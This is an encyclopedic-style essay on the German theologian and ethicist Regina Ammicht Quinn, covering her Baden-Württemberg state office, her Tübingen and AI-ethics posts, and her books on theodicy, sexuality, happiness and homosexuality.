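# Regina Ammicht Quinn: theologian and ethicist at the University of Tübingen

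## Training, academic posts and public offices

Regina Ammicht Quinn, born in Stuttgart in 1957, is a German Catholic theologian and ethicist at the University of Tübingen. Her 1992 book *Von Lissabon bis Auschwitz* (From Lisbon to Auschwitz) is a study of theodicy, the attempt to reconcile belief in a good and all-powerful God with the existence of evil and suffering. She also wrote on the body, sexuality and happiness. She then served in a state government, where she worked on relations between Christians, Muslims and the state, and later took up security technology and artificial intelligence.

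Ammicht Quinn is a theologian who works on surveillance and machine learning, and her place of work explains much of this combination. Theological ethics studies moral questions within theology, drawing on philosophical argument as well as a religious tradition. She has practised it at the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW, from its German initials), an interfaculty research centre of the university. Researchers at such a centre take their questions from other disciplines, and a lot of AI research now happens in Tübingen.

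Ammicht Quinn has also continued to write about some of theology's older subjects, including death and care. The entry *Ammicht Quinn, Regina 1957-* in IxTheo, a bibliographic database for theology, lists among her newest publications "Tod und Technologie" (Death and technology), on the idea of a digital afterlife, and an essay on care and its crises.

She trained in theology and German literature, and the same entry records her as a Germanist, a theologian, an ethicist and a professor.

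### State councillor in Baden-Württemberg

In 2010 Ammicht Quinn was *Staatsrätin* (state councillor) for intercultural and interreligious dialogue in the German state of Baden-Württemberg. Article 45 of the state constitution allows a government to include honorary state councillors as well as ministers, according to a government answer published by the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (the state parliament). "Honorary" translates *ehrenamtlich*, which describes a post that someone holds, but not as a paid profession, so a scholar could join the government without becoming a career politician.

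She was in office by late September 2010, under the state premier Stefan Mappus. The Landtag von Baden-Württemberg's *Protokoll über die 100. Sitzung vom 6. Oktober 2010* (2010), the minutes of the state parliament's 100th session, lists her as absent on official business. By 12 May 2011 the state had a new government, and the Landtag's minutes for that date name Gisela Erler as state councillor.

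A speech she gave about imams shows most clearly what she wanted from the post. On 28 and 29 September 2010 the Akademie der Diözese Rottenburg-Stuttgart, a Catholic academy, held a conference in Hohenheim, on the edge of Stuttgart, on imams and Islamic associations as partners for integration. Most of the roughly 160 participants were Muslim. According to the academy's yearbook, *Chronik 2010*, Ammicht Quinn told them that imams and teachers of Islam should in future come mainly from Germany and no longer mainly from abroad, because more and more Muslims were German citizens born in the country.

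She attached the condition that the majority approach Muslims openly and make room for them in political, religious and cultural life, and that Muslim immigrants be willing to integrate. She called education the key to many of these questions and welcomed the plan for a centre of Islamic studies at one of the state's universities.

There were clear practical reasons to train imams in Germany. In June the same academy had brought imams together with church and civic workers to discuss pastoral care, in Turkish, Bosnian and German. Quite a few of the imams knew German, and language courses in Turkey had helped, but the organisers still needed simultaneous interpreters. An imam who can't follow a conversation in a German hospital will struggle to comfort patients or deal with staff.

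At the September conference, Rauf Ceylan, a professor of Islamic religious education in Osnabrück, thought full training in Germany was well worth pursuing but warned against expecting too much of imams. Many came from abroad for only a few years, spoke little German, and were still settling in themselves. He thought training new imams was not enough and wanted further training for those already working. This seems right, and it limits her proposal, because a degree course that has not yet opened won't help congregations for the next several years.

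The sociologist Annette Treibel-Illian raised a different objection, arguing that the call to integrate had to address every group in society. Ammicht Quinn's two-way condition partly meets this objection, though it still requires "acceptance" from one side and "integration" from the other.

Erdinc Altuntas, who spoke for a state association of Islamic cultural centres, expected the financial troubles of Muslim associations to last until Islam had the same legal standing as Christianity. He wondered who would pay imams with German degrees, and suggested that they spend part of their time teaching religion in schools, as full-time church workers do.

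### The Islamic studies plan at Tübingen

Deutsche Welle's *Islamic education* (2010) reported that on 5 October 2010 Mappus and his science minister, Peter Frankenberg, announced that Tübingen would have Germany's first university department of Islamic studies. The announcement came a week after the conference and gave a location to the plan that Ammicht Quinn had welcomed. They planned for six full-time professors, preferably people who had spent at least part of their academic careers in Germany, and for a start in the winter semester of 2011–2012. The department was to train up to 320 imams for mosques, education and social work.

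The state councillor and her local Catholic bishop, Gebhard Fürst of Rottenburg-Stuttgart, largely agreed on the plan. In May 2010, while visiting the grand mufti in Sarajevo, Fürst had backed a centre in Tübingen as a scholarly partner for the university's Catholic and Protestant theology faculties. He also supported Islamic religious education in state schools and pointed out that it would need properly trained teachers.

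A government needs someone for religious dialogue to open a university theology department because Germany's state universities train clergy, but the state may not decide what a religion teaches. In Deutsche Welle's *The Limits of Academic Freedom* (2005), Stefan Muckel, a professor of public and church law in Cologne, explained that the state supplies the university and the church supplies the content. Treaties between the German states and the churches therefore give the churches a veto over appointments in theology.

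The Catholic form of this approval is the *nihil obstat* (Latin for "nothing stands in the way"), the Church's declaration that it has no objection to a candidate. Nobody can take up a chair of Catholic theology at a state university without it. The German bishops' rules, the Deutsche Bischofskonferenz's *Normen zur Erteilung des Nihil obstat bei der Berufung von Professoren*, state that teachers of theology need a commission from church authority because their teaching shares in the Church's official proclamation of the faith.

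This arrangement is hard to extend to Islam because it presupposes a religious body that can take responsibility for the content. The Muslims at the Hohenheim meetings belonged to several associations, with Turkish and Bosnian backgrounds and different leanings. The opening speaker at the June conference urged them to unite so that they could be recognised as a religious community. Most of the discussion after that was about smaller, practical steps, such as how Muslims could start pastoral work in hospitals and prisons. A state councillor who could talk with all of these groups was clearly useful.

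Her brief had a built-in difficulty, however. As its title shows, it combined *intercultural* dialogue, which in German politics usually means the integration of immigrants, with *interreligious* dialogue. In November 2010 the academy in Hohenheim devoted a conference to that link. The organisers saw a danger that Christian–Muslim dialogue would become a tool of integration policy, and that people would start to treat social problems as Islamic ones. Heiner Bielefeldt of the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg warned against using the dialogue for purely secular purposes. Hamideh Mohagheghi of the University of Paderborn was more interested in what believers could do together for society, a "dialogue of works".

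Ammicht Quinn's speech in September was closer to the integration side. She spoke as a member of a government, mostly about citizenship, education and participation, and hardly at all about doctrine. A government that may not define religious teaching has little else to discuss. Whether this counts as using religion for a secular purpose depends on what one thinks a government may properly want from a religious dialogue.

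She continued to discuss religious policy and interreligious dialogue after the change of government. In 2012 the journal *Amosinternational* printed a conversation with her on these subjects, *Dialogverweigerung ist das Problem, nicht die religiöse Vielfalt* ("The refusal of dialogue is the problem, not religious diversity").

### Spokesperson of the ethics centre

Ammicht Quinn next took up her main academic office, as joint spokesperson of the IZEW with Thomas Potthast. The centre's annual report for 2014 presents the two as newly elected. A spokesperson (*Sprecherin*) at a German research centre is the scholar whom colleagues choose to lead the institution and to represent it in the university and outside.

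She is professor of ethics at the centre. She also directed the university's Center for Gender and Diversity Research, a post close in subject to her books on the body and sexuality.

The sources differ slightly on when she stepped down as spokesperson of the IZEW. The better date is November 2023, from the centre's own review of that year. *Prof. Regina Ammicht Quinn*, a short biography on the website of the research network Cyber Valley, gives the end of 2023, but it covers the IZEW and the gender centre in a single sentence, so the date may be rounded.

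Ammicht Quinn stayed on as a senior professor, a position German universities offer to professors who have reached retirement age, and she still runs several research projects. The IZEW's review of 2025 lists her as a member of the centre's council.

### Offices in AI and research ethics

Most of her other posts concern AI or the conduct of research. She belongs to Tübingen's cluster of excellence for machine learning in science, a large publicly funded research group, and sat on its steering committee from 2019 to 2021. In November 2019 Cyber Valley's Public Advisory Board elected her as its spokesperson. The board is an independent committee that considers the ethical and social implications of the network's research projects. She has remained its spokesperson since giving up the leadership of the IZEW.

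Cyber Valley also lists her on the steering committee of Germany's national platform for AI and on the presidential commission for ethics in research at the Technical University of Berlin. She belongs to one of the working hubs of CIVIS, an alliance of European universities, and is building research contacts with Doshisha University in Japan.

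## The study of theodicy from Lisbon to Auschwitz

Ammicht Quinn wrote her doctoral thesis on theodicy. *Von Lissabon bis Auschwitz: Zum Paradigmawechsel in der Theodizeefrage* (From Lisbon to Auschwitz: On the paradigm shift in the question of theodicy) appeared in 1992 as volume 43 of a series on theological ethics. IxTheo's catalogue lists it only as a thesis, which could also mean a habilitation, the second thesis that traditionally qualifies scholars for a German professorship. But Langenhorst (2005), in *Theologie und Literatur*, a handbook of research on theology and literature, calls it a *Dissertation*, the German word for a doctoral thesis, and he labels habilitations separately.

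Believers in God usually hold that God is perfectly good and can do anything. Such a God would want to prevent terrible suffering and would be able to. Yet terrible suffering happens, so believers have to explain how such a God could allow it.

On 1 November 1755, All Saints' Day, an earthquake, a tsunami and fires destroyed much of Lisbon and killed tens of thousands of people, many of them in church. No human had caused this, so nobody could blame it on human wickedness. The disaster badly damaged many Enlightenment thinkers' confidence that the world was well arranged.

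At Auschwitz, the Nazis murdered about 1.1 million people, around a million of them Jews. Humans had obviously caused these deaths, and the questions were why God had let the murderers go on and whether anyone could decently offer the victims a justification. Döhn (2024), in *Gott nach Auschwitz denken*, writes that the Jewish thinkers Hans Jonas and Abraham Joshua Heschel both thought Auschwitz put the very concept of God in question, and that Christian theology can see it the same way.

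Five years after the thesis, Ammicht Quinn (1997) returned to the subject in *Von Lissabon bis Auschwitz*, an essay with nearly the same title, written for a volume on suffering. Its subtitle is a little more tentative, with "reflections on *a* paradigm shift" instead of "on *the* paradigm shift".

### Leibniz and the anniversary of 1946

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz coined the word "theodicy" and published his *Essais de Théodicée* in 1710. He argued that God knows every possible world and, being wise, good and all-powerful, creates the best of them. This world must therefore be the best possible one, and any world without its evils would have been worse as a whole. He distinguished metaphysical evil (the limits of every finite thing), physical evil (suffering) and moral evil (sin).

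Ammicht Quinn's first chapter is the longest in the book. Before reaching this argument, she devotes about seventeen pages to a poem Leibniz wrote on the death of his friend Queen Sophie Charlotte of Prussia in 1705. Earlier scholars had largely overlooked the poem. She ends this part under the heading "Existential question of theodicy and doctrinal system of theodicy", contrasting Leibniz's grief for his friend with his system, in which every death has its place. Her own proposal, four chapters later, depends on the same contrast.

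Ammicht Quinn takes her heading for the turning point after Lisbon from Voltaire's poem on the earthquake, which addresses the "deceived philosophers" who cry that all is well. She then moves ahead to 1946, a year after the end of the war, when Germans marked the 300th anniversary of Leibniz's birth. She sorts what they wrote about him into three groups: writings that held him up as a model and used his theodicy only implicitly, writings that rejected it as a false reconciliation, and writings that defended it openly. Her section on the defenders opens with the quotation "The best possible world can be full of tragedy."

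Leibniz's defenders had a point logically. Leibniz claimed only that no better world as a whole was possible, not that everything is pleasant, so Voltaire was attacking a more cheerful claim when he attacked "all is well". But in 1946 this defence implied that every possible world without the death camps would have been worse than the actual one. Some readers understandably thought this a false reconciliation.

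### German writers after the war

The second chapter is about *Bewältigungsliteratur* from 1945 to 1950, books in which German writers tried to come to terms with the Nazi past. Ammicht Quinn reads a memoir by Hans Carossa, a story and an address to Swiss friends by Gertrud von le Fort, and *Das Feuerzeichen* (The fire signal) by Werner Bergengruen. She relates this literature to the "inner emigration", the writers who stayed in Germany under Hitler but later said they had withdrawn inwardly from the regime.

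She calls what these writers did a "metaphysical elevation of history". The idea has philosophical precedent. In *Literatur und Destruktion*, a thesis on destructive behaviour in twentieth-century literature, Laustsen (2005) recounts that Hegel called world history itself the true theodicy because freedom gradually becomes real in it. Laustsen thinks the First World War had already made this reading of history untenable. Ammicht Quinn lists apocalypse and tragedy, old truths, and an attitude of purity and nobility among the features of the literature after the Second World War.

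One of her headings describes "the internalisation of guilt as theodicy". If guilt is mainly a matter between the soul and God, a writer can speak movingly about it without saying who did what to whom. The catastrophe then becomes a trial or judgement that leaves God's order intact.

Le Fort and Bergengruen were also the kind of authors Catholic scholars expected to find under "literature". According to Langenhorst, the standard Catholic encyclopedia of around 1960 ended its survey of German Christian writing with these two and Ruth Schaumann. Its 1997 edition covered modern literature from Rilke to Peter Handke. Ammicht Quinn's thesis is part of this change, because it next discusses a novelist many Catholics thought blasphemous.

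### *The Tin Drum* as a failed theodicy

In Günter Grass's *Die Blechtrommel* (The Tin Drum, 1959), Oskar Matzerath tells his life story from a mental hospital, where he is confined because of a murder case. Born in Danzig, he decides on his third birthday to stop growing, and he stays 94 centimetres tall and plays his drum through the Nazi years. The last heading of the chapter on postwar literature is "God's perspective", a drastic change from Oskar's viewpoint.

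Ammicht Quinn spends about forty-five pages on the novel. She looks for what has become of Leibniz's categories in the story, starting with moral evil, or guilt. Oskar claims to have helped cause the deaths of his mother and of both men who may have been his father. One of these men chokes on his Nazi party badge as Soviet soldiers enter the cellar, after Oskar hands it to him with the pin open. Ammicht Quinn puts a question mark after her heading "murderer of mother and father?" and calls a later part "the weed innocence", an apt phrase for a time when so many adults in Germany claimed to have known nothing.

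Next, under physical evil, she discusses everyday suffering and an "endless suffering from time". Third, in place of Leibniz's metaphysical evil, she puts "evil as a matter of faith", which covers the figures to whom Oskar looks for an explanation. He hangs his drum on a plaster statue of the boy Jesus and demands a miracle, and she quotes the novel's description of Jesus as the "most perfect Oskar". For God, she quotes a line saying that no Lord was there to tell anyone to arise, as God does when sending out prophets in the Bible. The Black Cook, a frightening figure from a children's rhyme, tells everyone in turn that they are to blame, which makes guilt universal but leaves it unexplained.

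Finally, she reads the whole novel as Oskar's *Confessiones*, after the autobiography in which Augustine confesses his sins to God and finds that his life had a direction. She asks who is putting whom on trial. In Leibniz, God is the defendant and human reason the court. Oskar is defendant, witness and defence counsel at once, and no judge appears. In the Leibniz chapter she writes of the "origin and meaning" of evil, but in the Grass chapter she writes of its origin and the *giving* of meaning to it, where Oskar has to supply the meaning himself. In her view, the theodicy fails.

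According to Langenhorst, Ammicht Quinn turns to novels because philosophers and theologians often deliberately treat evil in a "spiritualised" way, while literature offers a way of understanding it other than pure abstraction. He says she treats novels as artistically shaped testimony to authentic experience, and that this testimony is an essential support for her theology. She also found that many contemporary writers besides Grass took an intense interest in theodicy.

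Oskar is an invented character who often lies, so it is difficult to treat his account as testimony. Langenhorst criticises another theologian, Gerd Neuhaus, for using Albert Camus's novel *The Plague* without considering what kind of text a novel is. He doesn't criticise Ammicht Quinn for this, and her attention to the confessional form suggests that she had thought about the problem. He contrasts her with Karl-Josef Kuschel, who in a book of the same year treated literary works less as testimony than as worked-out conceptions of reality. Kuschel's approach seems safer for *The Tin Drum*, since it doesn't require Grass or Oskar to be a reliable witness. In 2006 Grass disclosed that he had served in the Waffen-SS at seventeen, which makes his novel about evaded guilt more authentic but less straightforward as testimony.

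Any theodicy built on testimony lacks the experience of the dead. The novelist Dieter Wellershoff, whom Laustsen quotes, explained that he had never written a novel about the war because a complete story would need the dead, who can no longer contribute to it.

Later work on Grass fits her reading of God's absence. In *Theologie bei Günter Grass*, Holzendorf (2021) finds that God is missing from Grass's texts, but that Grass never lets readers forget it is God who is missing.

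### Newer theodicies and their price

Ammicht Quinn begins the fourth chapter with history. She asks what happens when "Auschwitz" becomes a metaphor and whether the crime was unique, and she takes as examples of perpetrators Rudolf Höß, the camp's commandant, and Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations. She then turns to the theodicies that philosophers and theologians were defending when she wrote. She groups the two most traditional ones under "questions of price", describing evil as "the price of freedom" in one heading and "the price of the good" in the other.

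The free will defence explains evil as something God must allow if people are to be free. In *Leiden als Preis von Freiheit und Liebe?*, von Stosch (2006) describes its two parts. Moral evil comes from people misusing their freedom. Suffering from natural causes comes from the laws of nature, which defenders argue are so finely balanced that free human beings could not have evolved under any others. Von Stosch concedes that God still bears the final responsibility because God gave people their freedom. The defence therefore depends on whether freedom is worth the suffering that comes with it.

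Kuschel answered no. He argued that parents may respect a child's freedom, but would do everything in their power to help if the child were in appalling danger. A God who watched Auschwitz out of respect for freedom would be less moral than those parents. Von Stosch replies that God wants people as partners and friends, not as children. This reply is weak, because a decent person would also step in to stop a friend from committing murder or being murdered.

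Von Stosch responds at greater length to Elie Wiesel, the Auschwitz survivor and writer, who said that he would refuse a justification even if God offered him one. Von Stosch argues that only the person concerned can judge whether a life was worth its suffering. He cites a prisoner at Auschwitz who said that his short marriage outweighed everything he was going through there. If everyone eventually said yes to their own life, nobody would have decided on the victims' behalf that their suffering was worth it. Some people say no and mean it to be final, but people do revise final decisions, and von Stosch claims only that a Christian can rationally hope that an encounter with Christ after death will change their minds.

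The argument is careful, but it leaves every "yes" as open to revision as every "no", including the "yes" of the prisoner at Auschwitz. It also requires the victims to wait for an event that many of them did not believe in.

In the "soul-making" theodicy, which the philosopher John Hick made famous, evil is necessary for the good. A world without danger or loss would give people no chance to become brave, patient or compassionate, so God made a world in which they can grow. But suffering often destroys people instead, and many victims are small children. Armin Kreiner, a defender of the free will argument whom von Stosch quotes, saw the same problem with that argument, because most of the victims never got to enjoy the value for which they supposedly suffered. Hick answered that the growth continues after death and that the end will give the suffering a new meaning.

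Ammicht Quinn calls the criticism of these traditional theodicies *Kohärenzgefechte* ("coherence skirmishes"), a term that suggests impatience. Both sides argue over whether a set of statements is consistent, and the answer may be of little use to someone in mourning.

Her headings give each of the newer approaches a "problem", which for process theodicy is divine power. Process theologians hold that God can persuade but not compel. Loichinger, in *Das Theodizeeproblem in der aktuellen Religionsphilosophie und Theologie*, summarises their solution as the claim that evil comes from matter and its structures, which God can't change because he isn't all-powerful. Loichinger finds the free will defence and its soul-making variant far more convincing. A bitter story by Wiesel, which von Stosch discusses elsewhere, shows why a limited God is attractive after Auschwitz. A man warns some Jews not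 to pray so loudly, because God will hear them and learn that a few Jews are still alive in Europe. Readers who can't accept such a God may conclude that God has lost his power and can only look on, but then it is hard to say what they could still hope for from him.

In the same section, Ammicht Quinn considers the theology of the cross, in which God suffers along with the victims. The Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann argued in the 1970s that when the Son suffers on the cross, the Father suffers too. This answers the complaint that God is indifferent, but it does not end the suffering.

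In a theodicy of protest, the believer accepts God's power but questions his goodness, accusing God as Job does while still speaking to him. Pasternack (2026), in *Skeptical Theism, Soul Making, and Kant's Practical Response*, counts it among the less overtly philosophical strategies. Ammicht Quinn connects it with "the problem of human powerlessness", and it's fair to worry that people who can only protest have changed nothing. Protest also hardly justifies God, so the name "theodicy" fits it badly. Its defenders can answer that it at least doesn't ask victims to approve of what happened to them. Langenhorst describes a 1994 thesis on Wiesel in which Reinhold Boschki argued that a defiant prayer after Auschwitz already contains the accusation.

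### What "practical" and "authentic" mean

Ammicht Quinn herself proposes a "practical-authentic theodicy", using "practical" in the philosophical sense of concerning how people act and live. Langenhorst describes it as a change from a doctrinal theodicy, which is theoretical, to one that starts from experience and asks about God in the face of evil as an existential question. The book's last chapter begins with the relation of theory to practice and ends with a section called "From discourse to confession", meaning a confession of faith.

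The word "authentic" almost certainly comes from Immanuel Kant. In his 1791 essay *Über das Misslingen aller philosophischen Versuche in der Theodizee* (On the failure of all philosophical attempts at theodicy), Kant rejected nine defences of God. He then borrowed a distinction from law between "doctrinal" interpretation, which a scholar works out from the wording of a law and the lawgiver's known intentions, and "authentic" interpretation, which comes from the lawgiver himself. Kant argued that nobody can infer God's purposes from the world by theorising, but that God speaks through our practical reason, which tells us what we ought to do. Ammicht Quinn's contrast of "doctrinal" with "practical-authentic" uses Kant's exact terms. *Theodizee als Anthropodizee* (2017), an article on Kant's concept of theodicy, similarly describes a move from speculative to practical foundations.

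For Kant, however, an authentic theodicy gets its authority from God through moral reason, and experience can't supply it. In Langenhorst's account of Ammicht Quinn, "authentic" also describes the experience writers testify to. The two senses are closest in Job, Kant's own example. Partly to please God, Job's friends defend him with theories they can't know to be true, while Job says what he thinks. Kant admired this honesty, and a theologian who reads novels for testimony is looking for something very similar.

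Philosophers who take the doctrinal problem seriously will object that this changes the subject. Loichinger notes that, since the classical proofs of God no longer work, the existence of evil directly calls belief in God into question. Von Stosch likewise treats theodicy as a debate with atheism. An atheist who asks whether Christian belief is consistent will not be satisfied with a description of how believers live with suffering.

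Ammicht Quinn still includes some theory in her last chapter, in a short section on "the theological theory of theodicy" that follows her practical proposal. A more traditional author would have put it first. Theologians have also continued to work on the Kantian approach. *Die Fragilität religiöser Hoffnung* (Rediker 2021), for example, examines how practical theodicy might change after Kant. But if the atheist is right that the beliefs contradict each other, honest practice can't resolve the contradiction, so a practical theodicy still needs at least a modest theoretical defence.

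## Books on the body, sexuality and happiness

Ammicht Quinn's second large book, *Körper – Religion – Sexualität: Theologische Reflexionen zur Ethik der Geschlechter* (Body – Religion – Sexuality: Theological reflections on the ethics of the sexes), came out in 1999 and reached a third edition in 2004. It is very probably her habilitation thesis, because it followed her doctoral book by seven years and a University of Tübingen publication list has no other monograph by her before 2006. The list doesn't label the book a thesis, however.

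Ammicht Quinn asks how theologians can still speak about sex in moral terms, given what Christians have said about it for most of their history. She answers most concisely in an essay published in 2001, in the companion book to an exhibition on sex at the German Hygiene Museum in Dresden, and again in 2004. In it, she refers readers to the larger book for how the Bible treats the body and purity.

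In *können, sollen, wollen, dürfen, müssen* (can, should, want, may, must), Ammicht Quinn compares two stories about teenagers. In Frank Wedekind's play *Frühlings Erwachen* (Spring Awakening, 1891), fourteen-year-old Wendla asks where babies come from. Her mother will say only that a woman must love her husband with all her heart. Wendla becomes pregnant without having loved any man and dies from an abortion, still not knowing how she conceived. In Larry Clark's film *Kids* (1995), a boy called Telly talks very young girls into sex by promising them love. He prefers virgins and hopes to stay healthy, but he doesn't know that he already has HIV.

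Ammicht Quinn rejects a return to the overpowering sexual morality of the world in which Wendla dies. She also rejects the idea that sex has nothing to do with morality, because the girls in *Kids* are in danger in a world with no sexual morality. Sex is something people do to and with each other, so moral questions about it will come back even if everyone agrees to stop asking them. She jokes about a divorce between sexuality and morality, and a later title of hers, listed in IxTheo, continues the joke: "Things can't go on like this with the married couple 'Sexual Morality'!"

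A liberal critic could reply that Telly's conduct is wrong because he deceives people, and that seeing this takes no special sexual ethics. Ammicht Quinn would agree about the deception, but she thinks a list of wrongs leaves out most of what young people want to know.

### How Christians came to distrust the body

She finds no convincing basis in the Bible for the repressive tradition. In Genesis, human beings are created male and female before anyone sins. The Song of Songs returns to a garden with an apple tree, but there desire doesn't lead to damnation. Jesus speaks about divorce, but the Gospels record nothing from him about homosexuality, masturbation, prostitution or sex before marriage. He also dealt with women, including "impure" ones, more freely than was usual in his time.

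Her point about Jesus is an argument from silence, and defenders of the traditional teaching usually rely on Paul, who condemns sex between men in his letter to the Romans. It is harder to dismiss her more general observation that biblical writers treat the body as a place where God promises salvation, while later Christian writers often treated it as an obstacle.

Her main early source is Tertullian, a Christian author in North Africa. Around 220, by her dating, he urged his wife not to remarry after his death. He argued that God permitted marriage only out of necessity, and that a thing is not good just because it isn't bad.

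Ammicht Quinn gives three causes for the change. The first Christians expected the world to end soon, and when it didn't, attitudes that had made sense in the "last days" hardened into laws. Christians also absorbed the distance from the body that was common to Roman law, Roman medicine and Stoic philosophy. Finally, theologians began to read the Fall, the first sin in paradise, as a sexual event. She dates this reading from the end of the third century, which is too late to explain Tertullian, so the first two causes must explain most of the change in the early period.

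The sexual reading of the Fall had more influence on what followed. Origen (died 254) thought that people in paradise had lived as angelic beings without human bodies, and that sexual desire came with mortality. For Augustine, intercourse was free of sin only when a couple meant to have children. Medieval penitential books, which priests used to assign penances for sins, forbade married couples to have sex for forty days before Christmas and before Easter, every Saturday night, and for three nights before communion. Ammicht Quinn sees these rules as an attempt to keep sex and religion apart. The Capuchin friar Martin von Cochem (died 1712) wrote a prayer in which the bride assures God that she is marrying out of necessity, not lust. She then asks Christ to transform the misery of her marriage as he once turned water into wine at a wedding.

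Nietzsche wrote that Christianity gave Eros poison to drink, and that Eros survived but degenerated into a vice. Ammicht Quinn comments that it isn't so easy to contradict him.

### A smaller "ought"

The five verbs in the essay's title are the German modal verbs. She argues that a morality consisting of them necessarily produces collisions, in which people want what they may not have or ought to do what they can't. Some of these collisions are unavoidable, but a sexual morality made up entirely of them inevitably leads to unhappiness. She proposes replacing the leading question "What should I do?" with "How should I be? What can I do?"

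Ammicht Quinn limits "ought" to the absolute norms that govern all dealings between people: a ban on violence and exploitation, and a command to respect the other person's dignity and personhood. Both also apply to how people treat themselves.

For everything else she wants a *Strebensethik*, an ethics of striving in the tradition of Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas, which asks what a good life is and which attitudes help people live one. One reason is educational, because a sexual ethics made only of duties shrinks to a list of things to avoid, and young people stop listening. The other is theological. If sex belongs to God's good creation, theologians must have more to say about it than warnings.

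The proposal is less of a break with Rome than it sounds. She summarises the official teaching fairly and says that she hears no undertone of Tertullian in it. According to this teaching, God made human beings in his image and called them to love, either in celibacy or in marriage. Married love is whole, final and fruitful, and intercourse is its outward sign. Sex before marriage lacks finality, sex outside an existing marriage lacks wholeness, and sex that a couple has closed to conception lacks fruitfulness. In each case the gesture "lies" and is therefore a sin.

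Ammicht Quinn keeps all three marks but uses them to describe what is worth hoping for, whereas the Church uses them to decide which acts are permissible. She writes that sexuality *can succeed* where people don't split it off from the rest of themselves, and where it has finality, so that nobody is filling in time until the loneliness passes, a job abroad comes up or someone better appears. It can also succeed where it is fruitful, either through children or because a couple's love gives them energy for the world outside.

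Her argument from social change is the weaker part of the case. She describes how marriage once rested on a shared enterprise, such as a farm or a workshop, and now rests on a feeling, so that many people live in "serial monogamy", one faithful relationship after another. This shows that the old rules no longer match how people live, but not that the rules are wrong. She anticipates and rejects the charge of giving in to the spirit of the age. Finality is also hard to recognise from inside a relationship. A defender of the Church's rule can say that the wedding vow exists for this reason, to turn a hope into a public promise.

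The disagreement about fruitfulness goes deeper. Ammicht Quinn credits the encyclical *Humanae vitae* (1968), in which Pope Paul VI rejected artificial contraception, as the first Church document to put the couple's mutual love before procreation. This reading is generous, because the pope argued that nobody may separate love from procreation in any act of intercourse. In her wider sense of "fruitful", a couple can separate them and still live well.

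Ammicht Quinn describes good sexuality mostly by saying what it isn't. For example, she calls it a gift and not a commodity, so anyone who trades it for affection is offering something false in exchange. She also objects to treating sex as a sport, with training, performance and fairness to one's partner, because this promises to solve problems on the surface of the body when they lie elsewhere.

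### Happiness as a subject for ethics

*Glück – der Ernst des Lebens?* (Happiness – the serious side of life?) followed in 2006. German adults tell children starting school that *der Ernst des Lebens* is about to begin, which normally means the end of fun. Ammicht Quinn asks whether happiness might itself be the serious part. She had worked on the subject for years, and had published an article in 2002 with almost the same title, without the question mark.

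Ammicht Quinn's sexual ethics combines two traditions that disagree about whether happiness belongs in moral philosophy. Aristotle considered happiness the goal of all human action, and by happiness he meant a whole life that goes well, not just a pleasant state of mind. Aquinas agreed, but held that people find complete happiness only in God. Kant did not base morality on happiness, because people want different things and a duty has to bind everyone. Ammicht Quinn's small core of absolute norms is close to Kant, and around it she places an ethics concerned with the "happiness and unhappiness" of the lives people actually lead.

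Happiness in this sense is a life that succeeds (*gelingendes Leben*), an expression she shares with the Tübingen theologian Dietmar Mieth. She uses Telly to show how it differs from pleasure. He has plenty of pleasure, but in her reading he uses it to quiet his fear of death and his wish to be unforgettable. She reverses Freud's idea that people find substitutes for sexual satisfaction, and calls Telly's pleasure the substitute.

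If she is right about him, he would need a world in which people can admit their fears and get enough respect and affection without having to earn them through sex. More prohibitions would not help much. She gives the task of creating such a world to everyone, and to the Church in particular. Other people can do something about the conditions for happiness, which is a good reason to make it a matter for ethics.

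The word "succeed" carries a risk, however, because someone who is ill, lonely or poor may hear it as one more standard they fail to meet. Ammicht Quinn was alert to such standards. She wrote repeatedly about the modern cult of the body, including in "Young, beautiful, fit – and happy?" (2005), and in the essay on sexuality she worries about people who see their imperfect bodies as a barrier to love and meaning. Several of her articles also set *Glück* beside *Seligkeit*, the religious word for blessedness. One of them, from 2002, is about women "between the delight in living and the delight in suffering". As a theologian who had begun with theodicy, she had obvious reason to worry that Christians might learn to prefer suffering.

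### "We" and "the others"

Much of her writing on these subjects appeared in *Concilium*, an international Catholic journal published in several languages. She and Elsa Tamez of Costa Rica edited its issue *The body and religion* (2002). In that issue, Nadeau (2002) discussed the causes of Christianity's ambivalence about the body in *Einheit oder Dichotomie von Leib und Seele?* (Unity or dichotomy of body and soul?), and *Der überflüssige Leib* (The superfluous body) (2002) dealt with the utopias of information technology. She later co-edited issues on the abuse scandal in the Church (2004) and on AIDS (2007). She also contributed an article called "Don't laugh... the Church can change" to *¿Tiempo de cambio?* (Borgman, Junker-Kenny and Soskice, 2006), an issue on a possible time of change in the Church.

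Her clearest argument about homosexuality is in the introduction to the issue *Homosexualities* (2008), which she edited with Erik Borgman and Norbert Reck. *"Nosotros" y "los otros"* ("We" and "the others") (Ammicht Quinn, 2008) begins with the economist Amartya Sen, who holds that everyone has many identities at once. The same person can be a Christian, a vegetarian, a long-distance runner and a novelist. Reducing people to one of these identities diminishes them and can prepare the way for violence.

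She writes that people describe heterosexuals by their job, class, talent or nationality, but homosexuals by the sex of their partners. She calls this fixation itself a form of violence. Same-sex love occurs throughout history, but the notion of "homosexuality" as a disposition that defines a person is modern and far from universal.

Next she asks what people have objected to in same-sex relationships and finds three patterns. Same-sex couples don't have children together. Other people suspect them of limitless pleasure, which those people envy and despise. Same-sex couples also upset a hierarchy that people considered natural. In antiquity it mattered less whether a man slept with a man than who took the passive role, which was acceptable for women, slaves and youths but not for a free adult man. Women hardly appear in this way of thinking, yet it depends on contempt for whatever is considered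 feminine.

All three complaints now apply equally to heterosexuals, who use contraception, have sex without consequences and no longer accept that the man is in charge. So they don't distinguish homosexuals from heterosexuals, and the question becomes why heterosexuality counts as "normal".

On this basis, she criticises the Catechism of the Catholic Church, which asks Catholics to accept homosexual people with "respect, compassion and sensitivity" and to avoid "unjust discrimination" against them. She considers this an important step, but in the wrong direction. She argues that people offer compassion to someone with a serious deficiency, so the respect rests on disdain, and that "unjust discrimination" implies there is a just kind. In 1992 the Vatican's doctrinal office did list areas, including adoption and the hiring of teachers, in which it thought it fair to take sexual orientation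 into account.

Ammicht Quinn's conclusion is a "decolonisation of the mind", a phrase she takes from Sen. She wants to know why people need the category of homosexuality and what Christianity has contributed to it, rather than to move homosexuality from "bad" to "not so bad". The theologian and priest James Alison took a similar line in the same issue. In *Letter to a young gay Catholic*, Alison (2008) asks his reader how often a Catholic publication has addressed him as "you".

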